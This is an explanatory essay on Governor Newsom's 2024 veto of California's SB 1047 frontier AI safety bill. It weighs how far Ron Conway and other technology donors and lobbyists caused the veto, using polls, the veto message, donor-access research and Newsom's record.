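# Ron Conway, Silicon Valley donors and Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

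## The bill, the donors and what was reported

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom, a fellow Democrat and a former mayor of San Francisco, vetoed it on 29 September.

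Much of the technology industry had fought the bill, as had Ron Conway, an investor and long-standing donor to Newsom. Some of the bill's supporters concluded that Conway and donors like him had decided the outcome. They were alleging regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, through its own efforts, steers public decisions toward its interest and away from the public's. By this definition, the industry's efforts must have caused the decision. If Newsom would have vetoed the bill without hearing from any investor, the industry got what it wanted without regulatory capture. Assessing the allegation therefore depends largely on who spoke to him, what they said, and how anyone else learned of it.

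Both sides used the term "capture". Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, published an account of the fight drawn from anonymous supporters of the bill. Alexander recalls that many opponents had called SB 1047 itself an attempt at capture by the big AI companies. OpenAI, Meta and Google then came out against it.

### What the bill required

Wiener published a placeholder bill in September 2023 to gather support and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, according to *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (Trazzi, 2025). The Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill, which in California means that they helped to draft and promote it.

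The bill applied only to models above set thresholds of computing power and cost. A June amendment fixed the cost threshold at $100 million for a training run, because falling computing costs would otherwise have brought a growing number of ordinary models under the law. The bill would have required developers of models above the thresholds to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and to be able to shut down models under their control. The plan had to cover catastrophic uses, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or the making of chemical, nuclear or biological weapons.

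The bill would have enforced these duties through liability. According to Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), a company could have owed damages and penalties if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created a state Board of Frontier Models. According to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, it would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

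Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any catastrophe had happened, and would have created an enforcement division within the state's technology department. Wiener removed both provisions. KQED's *California Blinks* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thought the amended bill was "watered down" and its value mainly symbolic.

The bill passed the legislature easily. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) records eight votes for it and none against in one Assembly committee on 18 June, with three Republicans not voting. Published counts of the final votes disagree. For the Assembly vote on 28 August, KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* gives 41 to 16 in the text and 41 to 9 in a photo caption, while Alexander gives 49 to 15. Forty-one is a bare majority of the 80-seat Assembly,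 and members may add their votes after the result is announced, so the lower figures are probably early ones. For the Senate's last vote, Alexander gives 29 to 9 and the European Audiovisual Observatory gives 30 to 9. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which in the Assembly is 54 votes, more than any of the published counts.

### Conway and the two politicians

Conway made his name by investing in very young technology companies. Smith (2025), in *Ron Conway skewers Marc Benioff in board resignation after 25 years*, describes him as an early investor in Google and Facebook, and the technology news site The Information adds Airbnb, OpenAI, Twitter and Slack. At the time of the veto, he owned stakes in the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, a French company, according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a polemic in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

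Those holdings do not explain Conway's position very well. OpenAI opposed the bill, but Anthropic moved to qualified support after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions. Alexander blames Conway more than anyone except Newsom, but says he does not fully understand Conway's opposition, since his AI investments were no larger than many other people's. He thinks Conway may have acted out of a sincere belief in innovation.

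*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), by Jeremy B. White and Lara Korte of Politico, describes Conway as a fixture of San Francisco politics who had supported both Newsom and Wiener, the two men who mattered most to the bill. His best-known help to Newsom came in 2021, when the governor faced a recall, a special election on whether to remove him from office. The recall campaign had gained strength after Newsom broke his own pandemic rules to attend a dinner party. California limits how much a donor can give to a candidate for governor but not to a committee fighting a recall, and the technology industry gave generously.

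The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* lists Conway among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who gave over $100,000 each. Others include Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Reed Hastings of Netflix. Alexander puts Conway's gift at $200,000 and adds that Conway helped organise the industry against the recall. That figure is consistent with the newspaper's, but Alexander is the only source for it. The committee's state campaign filings are the authoritative source for the exact sum.

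Conway's giving reached well beyond California. He and his wife gave more than $5 million to help elect Democrats in the 2024 cycle, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Philadelphia. In August 2025 he was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million in commitments. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) covers the fund's campaign against a New York legislator behind an AI safety bill. Conway's backing of the fund suggests he cares a good deal about AI regulation, but it came almost a year after the veto and is not evidence of what he said to Newsom.

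People who fund a politician's campaigns generally find it easier to get a hearing, an advantage known as donor access. The most direct statement that Conway had it comes from Capitol Weekly, a Sacramento news site, which ranked him 80th in its Top 100 in 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. The entry says Conway does not show up in the Capitol himself but is "someone Gavin Newsom listens to on all things tech." It cites no source for this and says his effect on pending AI bills is unknown.

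### The reports of pressure

White and Korte's article is the strongest of the reports that tie Conway to SB 1047. They name him, with Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, among the wealthy venture capitalists who fought the bill as it moved through Sacramento. They also report that, after the veto, he pledged to work with Newsom on a "responsible and safe AI regulatory framework." They spoke on the record to people on both sides, including a spokesman for Newsom, Wiener and one of the bill's co-sponsors. Politico also ran the article under the headline "How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill," so citations under either headline refer to the same report.

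White and Korte do not describe any conversation between Conway and Newsom. The closest they come is a quote from Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, who said it is hard for a politician to go up against "people like a Ron Conway." Stewart was talking about the influence of rich donors in general, and about what a governor with presidential ambitions might fear from them.

The harsher claims come from Transformer. Its article on the veto says Conway "reportedly lobbied hard to kill the bill", "seemingly threatening to ruin Wiener's career" in the process. This is the only known published source for the threat. "Reportedly" implies that the story first came from someone else, and "seemingly" suggests that even the first account left doubt about whether Conway made a threat. The article doesn't name a witness, give a date or quote any threat, and it doesn't make clear whether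 Conway spoke to Wiener or to others about him.

No original source for either claim has turned up. One candidate is a profile of Conway by Josh Koehn, which The Information published on 20 September 2024, nine days before the veto. Koehn had been a communications director in the California legislature, and he also worked on The Information's coverage of the veto. But his profile was about Conway's part in pushing Joe Biden out of the presidential race. The site's summary covers Conway's partnership with Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and his feud with Andreessen, and it does not mention SB 1047. It quotes a confidant who says that "Ron on the warpath" is up at five in the morning and on the phone all day. The confidant was describing the effort against Biden, though the description would also fit a man who might pressure a state senator.

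Alexander's version is milder, saying that Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill" and "plausibly leads the list" of people to whom the governor owes favours. His material came from people who had worked for the bill and, he writes, wanted to tell their side of the story. They were much better placed to know who was working against them in the legislature than what a donor said to the governor in private, and Alexander does not claim that they knew the latter. He also refers readers to Politico for more, so his account is not fully independent of White and Korte's.

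Other coverage of the veto adds little about Conway. The Los Angeles Times mentions him only as a donor against the recall, and KQED and Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* do not mention him. Trazzi, who began work on a documentary about the bill in September 2024 and released it the following May, lists conflicts of interest among the bill's opponents. His list even includes a marriage between the Newsom and Pelosi families, but it does not include Conway.

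That same summer, three anonymous sources told CNBC that Conway had spoken directly to Pelosi about Biden's debate performance, and described what he told her. Conway's private calls do, then, sometimes reach the press, with sources and details of what he said. Nobody appears to have published a similar account of a call to Newsom about SB 1047 from people familiar with it. Conway's opposition to the bill is well supported, and he likely tried to persuade people in Sacramento, but the threat to Wiener remains an unsourced allegation.

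### The other routes to the governor

Conway was one of many opponents, and the opposition of several others is better documented. Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's venture capital firm, ran the most vocal campaign. In a June 2024 interview, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), an investor at the firm, objected that developers would be legally liable for what other people did with their models or turned them into. According to Transformer, the firm also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom's. Kinney had hosted the dinner party that contributed to the recall campaign. White and Korte don't name him, but they also report that opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor.

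Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. In June, Y Combinator organised a letter from founders against the bill, and its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, presented the letter as the voice of "Little Tech." *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Politico's California newsletter, 2024) noted that the bill explicitly targeted the biggest models, though about half of the companies Y Combinator supports were by then working on AI. Tan, like Conway, had ties to both sides. The Intercept (2026) names him among the donors to whom Wiener owes much of his political strength.

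There is less evidence about the role of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, than some accounts suggest. Alexander counts him among the bill's influential opponents and guesses that "something vaguely similar" to Conway's relationship with Newsom applied to him. White and Korte don't include him in their list of investors who fought the bill, and report only that he praised Newsom's leadership after the veto.

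Companies and their trade bodies opposed the bill openly. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and MPR News (2024) reports that trade groups representing Google and Meta also lobbied against it. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that many AI companies spent a year trying to influence the governor and lawmakers alongside the California Chamber of Commerce. On 12 September the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for firms like Conway's, formally asked Newsom to veto the bill, writing on behalf of hundreds of venture firms and the companies they fund (NVCA, 2024).

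Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, represents part of Silicon Valley. In early August she warned Wiener, in a letter that the committee's Democrats published, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom. Roll Call lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The eight argued that methods for measuring AI risk were still at an early stage and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while neglecting present ones such as deepfakes. Lofgren also wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly and contacted state lawmakers before a key vote.

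Pelosi then issued a public statement calling the bill ill-informed. Trazzi considers all this extremely unusual, since members of Congress seldom comment on state bills and Pelosi had never opposed a member of her own party from her own district in that way. He also noticed the same talking points in one letter after another. They seem to have started with Andreessen Horowitz, then spread to the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, the members of Congress and finally Pelosi.

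Pelosi is close to Newsom and worked closely with Conway that summer, so Conway could have reached the governor through her as easily as by calling him, though no report says he did. She also had her own reason to oppose the bill. Wiener wanted her seat in Congress and was a potential rival to her daughter for it, and many people in San Francisco read her statement as a blow against him.

During the month Newsom had to decide, KQED reports, his office heard from industry insiders for and against the bill and from Hollywood celebrities who wanted him to sign it. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill. Wiener met with its fiercest critics, including Andreessen Horowitz, but said the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was moving through the legislature.

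### What disclosure rules would show

California's Political Reform Act of 1974 covers much less than lobbying in the ordinary sense, which is anyone's attempt to persuade an official about a decision. Under the Act, a lobbyist is roughly someone paid to communicate directly with state officials to influence what they do, including a governor's choice to sign or veto a bill. Lobbyists have to register, and the companies that employ them file quarterly reports listing what they paid and which bills they tried to influence.

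Even registered lobbying is reported in little detail. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 on lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times. That total covers SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, and the filings do not break it down by bill or record who spoke to whom. They show that Andreessen Horowitz paid a lobbying firm, but not whether Kinney ever raised the bill with Newsom.

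These rules don't cover an investor who calls the governor on his own behalf. Nobody pays him to make the call, so he is not a lobbyist and has nothing to report. The Act also covers people who spend $5,000 or more in a quarter on influencing state decisions, but a phone call costs almost nothing. If Conway had hired a lobbyist, the payment would be on file, but no form would show a call or text message from him to Newsom. California's public records law also exempts correspondence with the governor's office from disclosure.

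Newsom acknowledged such calls days before the veto, when he said of SB 1047 that "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He did not say who had been calling. His campaign finance reports list every substantial donor, with the date and size of each gift, so Conway's donations are much better documented than anything he may have said.

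## The case that donor pressure decided the veto

The supporters' case is circumstantial. Without a witness to any private conversation, they infer the pressure from Newsom's political position and from the weakness of the reasons he gave. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Newsom owed wealthy technology donors for their help against the recall, and he would need them again if he ran for president.
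2. Conway and other investors of that kind wanted the bill vetoed.
3. The legislature and most voters wanted it signed.
4. The reasons Newsom gave in public do not explain why he refused.
5. The donors' influence is therefore the best explanation left.

Nobody disputes the recall donations or the investors' opposition to the bill. The case that donor pressure decided the veto depends on what the polls measured, how seriously to take the veto message, and whether a weak public explanation is evidence of donor pressure or of something else.

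### Donors or the industry in general

Few who blamed pressure for the veto blamed donors in particular. Transformer made the most direct claim, naming Conway among the "power brokers" whom Newsom, with presidential ambitions, thought too risky to alienate. Catie Stewart, the consultant who once worked for Wiener, said in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that for a politician looking at a presidential run in the next four to eight years, having angered "a lot of tech donors particularly" is "a scary thing." She did not claim to know that Newsom was scared. Scott Alexander, who thinks Newsom owed Conway favours, said the donors won because they had spent decades building political influence, while AI safety advocates were newcomers who had never thought to help a governor survive a recall.

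Most of the others blamed the industry. Teri Olle directs Economic Security California Action, the state arm of one of the bill's co-sponsors. In a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, she attributed the bill's failure to the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry." She named no donor and did not mention campaign contributions. Nicole Gill, who runs an advocacy group that had campaigned for the bill, said in a statement from Accountable Tech (2024) that Newsom "caved to industry pressure." The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that Newsom was in the pocket of lobbyists. In Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the veto the result of an industry pressure campaign, but in a Guardian opinion piece he wrote that Pelosi's statement had probably been the "death knell."

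Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the bill closely, was more careful about the cause. He thought Newsom vetoed it because he worried about its effect on the industry, gave in to lobbying, or believed a veto would help him become president, or for some mixture of these reasons. Only giving in to lobbying would clearly count as capture.

It is much easier to show that the industry pressed for a veto than that donors decided it. Companies wrote public letters and hired registered lobbyists. The claim that donations decided the veto assumes that Newsom would have signed the bill if he had heard the same arguments from non-donors.

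Donations may also have influenced the veto indirectly, through the members of Congress who asked for it. For The American Prospect, Lovely examined the 20 largest sources of career contributions to each of Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, and found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors, including gifts from their employees. But all three represent parts of Silicon Valley, where people in technology would probably give to their local representative anyway, and the total covers their whole careers.

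The argument that Newsom's presidential ambitions explain the veto also has a weakness. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Newsom risks alienating Big Tech and Agriculture ahead of 2028* applied the same reasoning to SB 53, the narrower successor bill, but Newsom signed it.

### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that its standards did not depend on how people used a model. A large system would face strict standards even for its most basic functions, whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were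 heading.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he said the state might well have to regulate alone if Congress did nothing.

The bill's supporters did not believe Newsom's objection that it left out small models. Opponents had complained for months that the bill would hurt start-ups, and Wiener had included a cost threshold to exempt them. Covering small models too would have turned more of the industry against the bill. Transformer called Newsom's logic "nonsensical" because broader legislation had even less chance of passing. Alexander could not think of anyone who opposed the bill for leaving small models out, and Piper predicted that Newsom would veto a more comprehensive bill too. Mowshowitz pointed out that only weeks earlier Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect," which is close to the opposite complaint. Wiener said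 he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to change the bill.

These are good reasons to doubt that Newsom would have signed a broader version. They are weaker evidence that he hid his real reason, because he did say he was worried about innovation. His sentence about small models ends with a warning about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement," though he gave this concern less prominence than the supposed gap in the bill.

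Newsom's objections are also more consistent if he wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Such a law would regulate a small model that helped decide who received medical treatment more strictly than a large one that drafted emails. One of Alexander's sources read the veto message this way. Alexander replied that rules about use would not address the bill's main concern, because a terrorist group that adapted a powerful model would not obey Californian law, and only the developer could have built in safeguards beforehand. That is a strong objection to the policy, but Newsom could still have believed in it.

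The best-known defence of Newsom's sincerity came from Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024), published the day after the veto, Ball called the decision wise because the bill tried to do too much at once. Besides imposing liability, it would have made data centres verify their customers' identities and created a new auditing industry with its own regulator. Ball believed Newsom's promise of more regulation, noting that Newsom, by his own count, had signed 17 other AI bills that session. Ball did not welcome more regulation, because he expected rules on how AI is used to overload businesses with paperwork, so he was not simply praising a decision he liked.

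Ball's defence was limited, however. Mowshowitz reports that Ball corrected him, saying he had meant only that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI in future. Nobody in the debate seems to have argued that Newsom would have signed the bill if it had covered more models.

If Newsom's objection about small models was a pretext, that shows only that he had another reason. It could have been gratitude to donors, concern about the state's technology tax revenue, or dislike of the bill.

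### What the polls measured

Before September 2024 each side had its own polls, and the wording largely determined the results. In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a poll by Bold Decision. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. The question gave no argument for the bill and told voters that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats," and that companies might leave the state.

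Wiener called this the most manipulative question he had ever seen and said it described "a made-up bill." The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill's text on financial penalties. The bill did contain penalties, but its cost threshold would have exempted small start-ups.

Supporters' polls also had problems. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, found 70% support in August with a question that described safety tests and liability for catastrophes but gave no opposing argument. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a national survey of 1,136 registered voters, asked a similar question. It described a bill that would require companies to test their most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards if the tests showed a risk of catastrophic harm. After reading this, 78% supported the bill and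 12% opposed it. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, this time without a "not sure" option, and 80% chose signing. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, had commissioned the survey and put the higher figure in its headline, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

The most useful poll is one that Ball, who had criticised AIPI's earlier surveys, wrote together with AIPI's director, Daniel Colson. The main question described the bill's requirements, then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and the supporters' argument that powerful models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of 1,018 likely California voters supported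 the bill and 25% opposed it. A majority of Republicans were in favour.

The supporters' lead shrank as respondents heard more. After a fuller set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. When the poll named prominent people and groups on each side, such as Elon Musk for the bill and Nancy Pelosi against it, the split was 48% to 33%. Supporters stayed ahead throughout, which suggests that Californians favoured the bill when someone explained it to them.

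It is less clear that voters cared much about the bill. AIPI itself describes AI as a less salient political issue than many others, and few voters were likely to turn against a governor over a bill they had just learned about from a survey. This is compatible with the supporters' argument, since a few donors with strong views may easily outweigh millions of voters with weak ones. But low interest also meant that a governor who simply disliked the bill could veto it at little political risk.

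### Conway's motive

The case would be stronger if Conway had a clear financial reason to kill the bill, but his reported stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic gave him conflicting incentives. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that Anthropic declined to support or oppose the final bill outright. According to Pluribus News, however, the company told Newsom that the amended version was "substantially improved," to the point where its "benefits likely outweigh its costs."

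Conway's older investments may have given him a financial reason to oppose the bill. His firm, SV Angel, lists Google and Meta among the companies it has worked with, and both opposed SB 1047. But early investors often sell their shares once a company is public, and the list does not show what he still owned in 2024.

He may also have had a broader interest. Conway invests mainly in young companies, many of which build products on models that larger firms release for anyone to use. If liability had made the larger firms more cautious about releasing models, start-ups far below the bill's cost threshold could have suffered. Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz made similar arguments publicly. No published statement from Conway shows whether he agreed.

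The charge of capture could be true even if Conway was not greedy, because a donor who sincerely believes that a safety law will damage innovation can still use his access to get it vetoed. But Conway's motive is not known, which makes it hard to say how much he would have been willing to do.

### Fei-Fei Li's appointment

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "guardrails" for AI. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose objections Pelosi had cited, would lead the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

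The bill's supporters saw this as further evidence of whom Newsom listened to. Li had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Brice. Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers. Lovely complained in The Guardian that Li had attacked the bill in a Fortune opinion piece without disclosing this. Olle told White and Korte that it was "ironic" to ask such outspoken opponents of the bill to design safeguards, and doubted that anything meaningful would come of it.

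Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the people who were building AI, including those in universities and start-ups. If their involvement was a conflict of interest, she said, then so was the involvement of the large technology companies, which had always had the most say. This is a reasonable defence of consulting people with interests in the industry, but it does not address the complaint about disclosure.

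The appointment cannot have caused the veto, but it shows that Newsom trusted a prominent opponent who shared investors with the campaign. The group's work did not confirm Olle's fears. Its draft report, described in SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025), urged lawmakers to anticipate risks that had not yet appeared, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53.

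### How donations could work without a bargain

The donations could have mattered even if Newsom and Conway struck no deal. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment on Congress, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016). The researchers worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked each of 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its local members. All the offices belonged to representatives of one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill.

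All the members had donated to political campaigns, but only some of the offices learned this. Kalla and Broockman grouped the offices in threes with similar voting records, districts and seniority. They randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email describing the members as "active political donors." The other two received the same email with "concerned constituents" instead. Because the assignment was random, any consistent difference in the replies must have come from the wording.

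| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting, and that difference could easily be due to chance, but they were much more likely to meet someone senior. The percentages are based on small numbers of offices. Of the 64 that heard about donors, eight offered a chief of staff or the representative in person, compared with three of the other 127. Even so, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain, with about a 7% probability of a gap that large arising by chance.

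The emails did not say that anyone had given to the representative they were addressed to, so the offices were not repaying a known favour. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a politician may hope for a first donation, or want to keep the donor from funding an opponent. Staff may also take a donation as a sign that someone shares the politician's views or knows the subject. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, they add that these were unknown people who had not made huge gifts, and that big donors presumably get a hearing far more easily.

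The experiment supports the claim that Conway's donations helped him to be heard. It is much weaker evidence about the veto, because Kalla and Broockman could not tell whether the meetings changed anyone's position. Only nine representatives co-sponsored the chemical bill during the study, and the proportion was the same among offices that heard about donors as among those that did not. Earlier research on whether contributions influence politicians was also mostly inconclusive or conflicting.

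Newsom's situation also differed from that of a congressional office. SB 1047 was one of the most prominent bills of the year, and film stars and leading scientists were asking him to sign it, so its supporters could get his attention without donating. Donor access would have mattered most if private conversations late in the process could still change his mind, and his remark about "the last person on the call" suggests that they could.

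## The case that Newsom followed his own judgment

Newsom was close to the technology industry long before Conway gave money against the recall. He was a San Francisco supervisor during the boom of the 1990s and later the city's mayor. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, attended his 2008 wedding, the Los Angeles Times reports, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, is godfather to his oldest child. Newsom also had a grievance about regulation from his time as a businessman, when a city rule required him to put a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop. His irritation helped draw him into government.

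A governor with this history might well have vetoed SB 1047 without pressure from donors, and the timing of his public remarks gives this account some support. In May 2024, before Y Combinator and members of Congress sent their letters, Newsom told an AI symposium that California could end up "in a perilous position" if it overregulated and chased "a shiny object," according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. On 17 September he spoke in similar terms at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference, saying, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) adds that he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. Backstage at an AI conference that month, he listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing.

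Even some of Newsom's critics describe him as acting on his beliefs. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation and wants stronger protection for workers, called him "enamored" with tech and said his favourite word was "innovation."

But the industry may also influence Newsom through his friendships. Someone who spends decades among founders and investors can come to share their outlook without anyone applying pressure. If that kind of influence counts as the industry's own efforts, showing that Newsom was sincere does not disprove capture. It does rule out the narrower claim that he vetoed the bill because donors pressured him.

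### The governor's defenders

Most of the people who defended Newsom's independence had an interest in doing so. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* reports that his spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and could protect the public while fostering innovation. Dee Dee Myers, whose job was to promote the state's economy as head of Newsom's office of business and economic development, told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted "a thoughtful process of regulation that balances different interests."

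Todd O'Boyle, a policy director at the Chamber of Progress, denied that Newsom was "too close to the tech community" and said the industry would have liked him to decide plenty of issues differently. The Chamber of Progress is a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon. Jim Wunderman, who leads the Bay Area Council, a business coalition that includes major technology companies, said Newsom understood that tech was "the major business of the state." Both groups had signed a joint letter, published by the trade group NetChoice (2024), asking Newsom to veto the bill.

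Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with "that much organized local opposition," especially from the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. She also called him "quite risk-averse." Her explanation does not clearly support either side, because the bill's supporters also blamed organised opposition for the veto.

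Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, had no obvious stake in the bill. He told KQED that many people in Sacramento could not predict how it would affect AI companies, and that a veto may have seemed safer with so many people in the industry calling the bill dangerous. Kousser was speculating, but his account is plausible. Under it, Newsom could have made up his own mind while relying heavily on what the industry told him.

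### The state's dependence on technology taxes

When technology companies pay employees in shares, California taxes the shares as ordinary pay, so the state collects more when share prices rise. Bloomberg's *Tech Driven Stock Market Rally Helps Steady California Budget* (2024) reports that stock pay at four companies accounted for almost 10% of the state's income tax withholding in the first half of 2024. According to CalMatters (2026), stock pay at some of the largest technology companies made up a little over 6% when the state's analysts first calculated the figure.

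The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, estimates the sum at roughly $10 billion a year. Withholding brings in about 70% of California's income tax, so stock pay at these companies provides around 7% of the total. That excludes the tax investors and founders pay when they sell shares. The revenue is also unreliable. The number of Californian companies going public fell from 195 in 2021 to 30 in 2023, according to KQED's *Why California's Tech Industry Tax Contributions Are a Double-Edged Sword*, and the state had fewer newly rich employees to tax.

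Any governor would have reason to worry about this revenue, whoever had funded his campaigns. It is less clear that SB 1047 threatened it. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI suggested companies would leave, Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based. He also pointed out that the industry had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and that none had followed. Newsom may still have thought the risk was not worth taking.

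### His record before the veto

Newsom had rejected limits on the industry before. In 2023 he vetoed a bill backed by the Teamsters union that would have required a human operator in driverless vehicles weighing over 10,000 pounds. He vetoed a similar bill the day before he vetoed SB 1047, saying its backers had refused his amendments. He also took part in a deal that replaced a bill to make Google and Meta pay for news. Under the deal, Google and the state would spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research, a fraction of what the bill could have cost the companies.

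But Newsom had also signed laws that the industry disliked. In 2022 he signed a law requiring online services to protect children's privacy. NetChoice sued to block it, and Newsom complained angrily to technology executives about the lawsuit. In 2024 he signed SB 976, which limits "addictive feeds" for minors, over the objections of NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress. That September he signed laws against deceptive deepfakes in election advertising and the unauthorised copying of performers' voices and likenesses. *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047* (Friedland, 2024) lists two more, on disclosing training data and watermarking AI-generated content. According to Wiener, some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the session's other AI bills.

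Scott Alexander suspected that Newsom signed the lesser AI bills to make up for the veto, but that motive cannot explain the 2022 law, which predates SB 1047. Newsom's record fits a governor who regulates harms he can already see but protects young industries in which California leads. The record is weaker evidence about Conway's influence, because a law on social media feeds costs Meta far more than it costs someone who invests in new companies.

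Other Democratic governors were also reluctant to accept broad AI bills. Pluribus News reports that Jared Polis of Colorado signed one reluctantly in 2024, and that Ned Lamont of Connecticut effectively killed another by threatening a veto. Both governors also faced industry lobbying, but their reluctance suggests that a governor friendly to technology could oppose such a bill without owing Conway anything.

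### The objections and the replies

The most serious objection concerned open-weight models, usually called open source in the debate, which developers publish for anyone to download and alter. In her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren argued that smaller companies depended on these models because they could not afford to build their own. If the law held the original developer liable for other people's misuse, she wrote, developers would stop releasing them. Fei-Fei Li added that the bill's shutdown requirement would destroy open source, since a developer cannot switch off copies it no longer controls.

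The bill's supporters had a good answer to Li. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary mostly sympathetic to the bill, explains that a June amendment limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control. One clause still referred to covered models in general, so her reading had some basis until the final amendments fixed the wording.

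Lofgren's point about liability was stronger. Brookings accepts that the bill would have discouraged developers from releasing a model if a jury might find the release careless. Trazzi agrees that it would have discouraged Meta in particular. Supporters argued that some caution was justified, because a determined person could remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Developers might also have been liable under ordinary negligence law without the bill.

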